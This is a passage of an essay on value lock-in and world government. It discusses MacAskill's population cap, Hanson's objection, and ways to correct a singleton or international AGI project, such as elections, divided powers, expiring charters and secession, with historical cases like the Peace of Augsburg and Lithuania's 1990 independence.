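A world that lets people move freely could still end up with one dominant community. MacAskill proposes limiting a country's population to prevent this, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. The limit is also an example of his lock-in paradox, because it would have to be permanent to keep everything else open. If some values will become permanent anyway, he would rather they were open-minded and exploratory than narrow and unreflective, according to Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023).

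The cap would also restrict successful countries. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so a limit of 10 percent would require both to split up. A well-governed country at the limit might have to turn away people fleeing a badly governed one, which would weaken the filter that Nozick relies on. Good ideas could still spread, though, because the successful country could divide in two or others could copy its laws.

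Enforcing the cap is harder. Antitrust law works because companies have a government above them. If a world authority could reliably impose the cap on every country, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Otherwise, countries would have to enforce the cap on one another. Suppose one country grows until it has 30 percent of the world's military power. The others have 70 percent between them, so an alliance with only half of that power could outmatch it. If the country reaches 60 percent, even an alliance of all the others would be weaker. An alliance therefore has to act early, and doing so may mean war.

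In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill has combined two ways values could stop changing. One power might take over and impose its values on everyone, or long competition might settle on whichever values survive best. MacAskill would regulate competition to prevent the second outcome, but Hanson thinks any body strong enough to do this could bring about the first. He guesses that values would converge a lot faster under such a body than under continued competition. MacAskill can hardly dismiss the danger, since establishing a world government is, as Reason reports, one of the standard examples of lock-in.

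Hanson's answer identifies a real cost, but it is in tension with his doubt, in the same review, that any power could keep its values stable for very long. Firms, nations and individuals all change their values, he argues, and software degrades as it ages. If he is right about that, a body that regulated competition might decay or drift instead of freezing the world's values. It could still prevent good changes for centuries. Whether it could do so permanently depends on whether AI can keep an institution's values stable, as Finnveden and colleagues expect, when human organizations have failed to.

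Schliesser makes a different criticism in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), that MacAskill pays too much attention to technology and too little to the institutions that prevent empires and keep a variety of cultures alive. He believes such variety is possible without permanent war. If so, the best protection might be institutions that keep any one power from dominating, including the power that enforces the peace.

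### Who corrects the peacekeeper?

Competition among communities does not correct the authority above them. Suppose UniGov's class for children contains a serious falsehood. Children in every community will learn it, so people can't escape it by moving or discover it by comparing communities. Nozick says he has nothing special to add to what others have written about controlling central authorities. Alexander imagines a population that is extremely patriotic about UniGov, which would make its mistakes harder to notice.

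The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of mostly German territories, shows how a peacekeeper can threaten the peace by taking sides. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and leave. For about sixty years this prevented a general religious war in the empire. But the emperors, who were responsible for keeping the peace, were themselves Catholic. In 1629, during the Thirty Years' War, Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to give back church lands they had taken since 1552. Sweden invaded the following year, and the settlement of 1648 canceled most of the order, but a singleton that took sides would face no outside power able to stop it.

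Romer tried to solve a smaller version of the problem. In his original plan, as e-flux's *Charter Citizen* describes it, a trustworthy foreign country would guarantee each charter city's laws. A singleton has no foreign country to turn to, so any correction has to come from inside it.

*A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online debate, covers both sides of this question. One debater imagines a coordinating body above small states that compete fiercely in business, culture and sports, but expects the body itself to be badly designed because it has no competitors. A commenter replies that the American government would hardly change if no other country could compete with it, because domestic politics keeps it in order. The other debater answers that without outside pressure the states might break away. Nobody can test who is right, because the United States has always had rivals.

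**Elections** let voters remove leaders even if the leaders deny having made a mistake. Johnson contrasts this with China's harsh "zero-COVID" lockdowns of 2022, which he blames on the concentration of power in Xi's hands. But China abandoned them that December, after street protests, economic trouble and outbreaks it could not contain. Chinese viewers had also been watching maskless crowds at the World Cup in Qatar. Voters under a singleton would have no outside country for comparison, though a province with different rules might serve the same purpose.

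Voters can also choose leaders who make correction harder. MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army. In the countries most likely to join an international AGI project, only 31 percent did. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore favor a coalition of democracies over a global democracy. But people outside the coalition would have no vote in it, even if its mistakes harmed them most. They would depend on its promise to share benefits and respect their sovereignty.

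**Divided powers** let a court, a legislature or a member government act when the leadership will not. MacAskill and Hadshar want several governments to control the project, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. They would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain power by creating digital citizens. Suppose one member has 300 million people and three quarters of the votes, and another has 100 million people and one quarter. If the smaller one adds 900 million digital citizens, it will have 77 percent of the combined population but still only a quarter of the votes. Fixed shares prevent a takeover, but they also deny digital citizens an equal say, if those citizens have moral claims of their own. Dividing powers also cannot correct an error that every branch shares.

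**Expiring charters** deal with outdated rules by forcing members to reconsider them. MacAskill and Hadshar propose that the project begin under an interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. When a law expires, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, whereas an ordinary law stays until its opponents win a vote to repeal it. Members can therefore refuse to renew a law to correct an error that the leadership denies.

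Leaders could use each term to make their next renewal safer. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* warns that people who entrench themselves for a short time may reach "lock-in escape velocity", and that even a minimal set of shared norms could gradually lead to much more. Suppose a bad interim government has a 20 percent chance of losing each renewal. It has about a 1 percent chance of surviving twenty renewals. If it instead halves its risk of losing after every renewal, it has a 65 percent chance of surviving forever.

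If the leaders still control the army and the AI systems when the expiry date arrives, they can ignore it. Member governments would be safer if the systems stopped obeying the central board on that date unless enough members renewed its authority, and if the board could not change that rule.

**A right to secede** lets a single province act without persuading anyone else. It could then try a policy the authority condemns and provide the example that voters elsewhere lack. The Soviet constitution gave each republic this right. But when Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow cut off its oil and passed a law that required a two-thirds vote and a wait of up to five years. The following January, Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius. Moscow accepted Lithuania's independence only after a failed coup in August 1991 had wrecked the central government. Britain, by contrast,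 voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, which had no army to stop it, and left in 2020.

A singleton could by definition stop a province from leaving, so the province's right to leave would depend on the singleton's willingness to keep its word. If the province could defend itself, it would be a rival, and the central authority would no longer be a singleton. If the authority let the province go but kept it disarmed, the province could set its own laws only as long as the authority tolerated them.

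Distance might change this. One participant in the online debate wants to forbid settlements on Mars and other planets until a world government can manage them, because the speed of light would otherwise divide humanity permanently into competing factions. Someone worried about an authority that denies its errors could see that division as a reason to allow settlements. Settlers around another star would be years away even at the speed of light, and they could try what Earth had forbidden. People on Earth could learn from them only if the authority on Earth let the news through.
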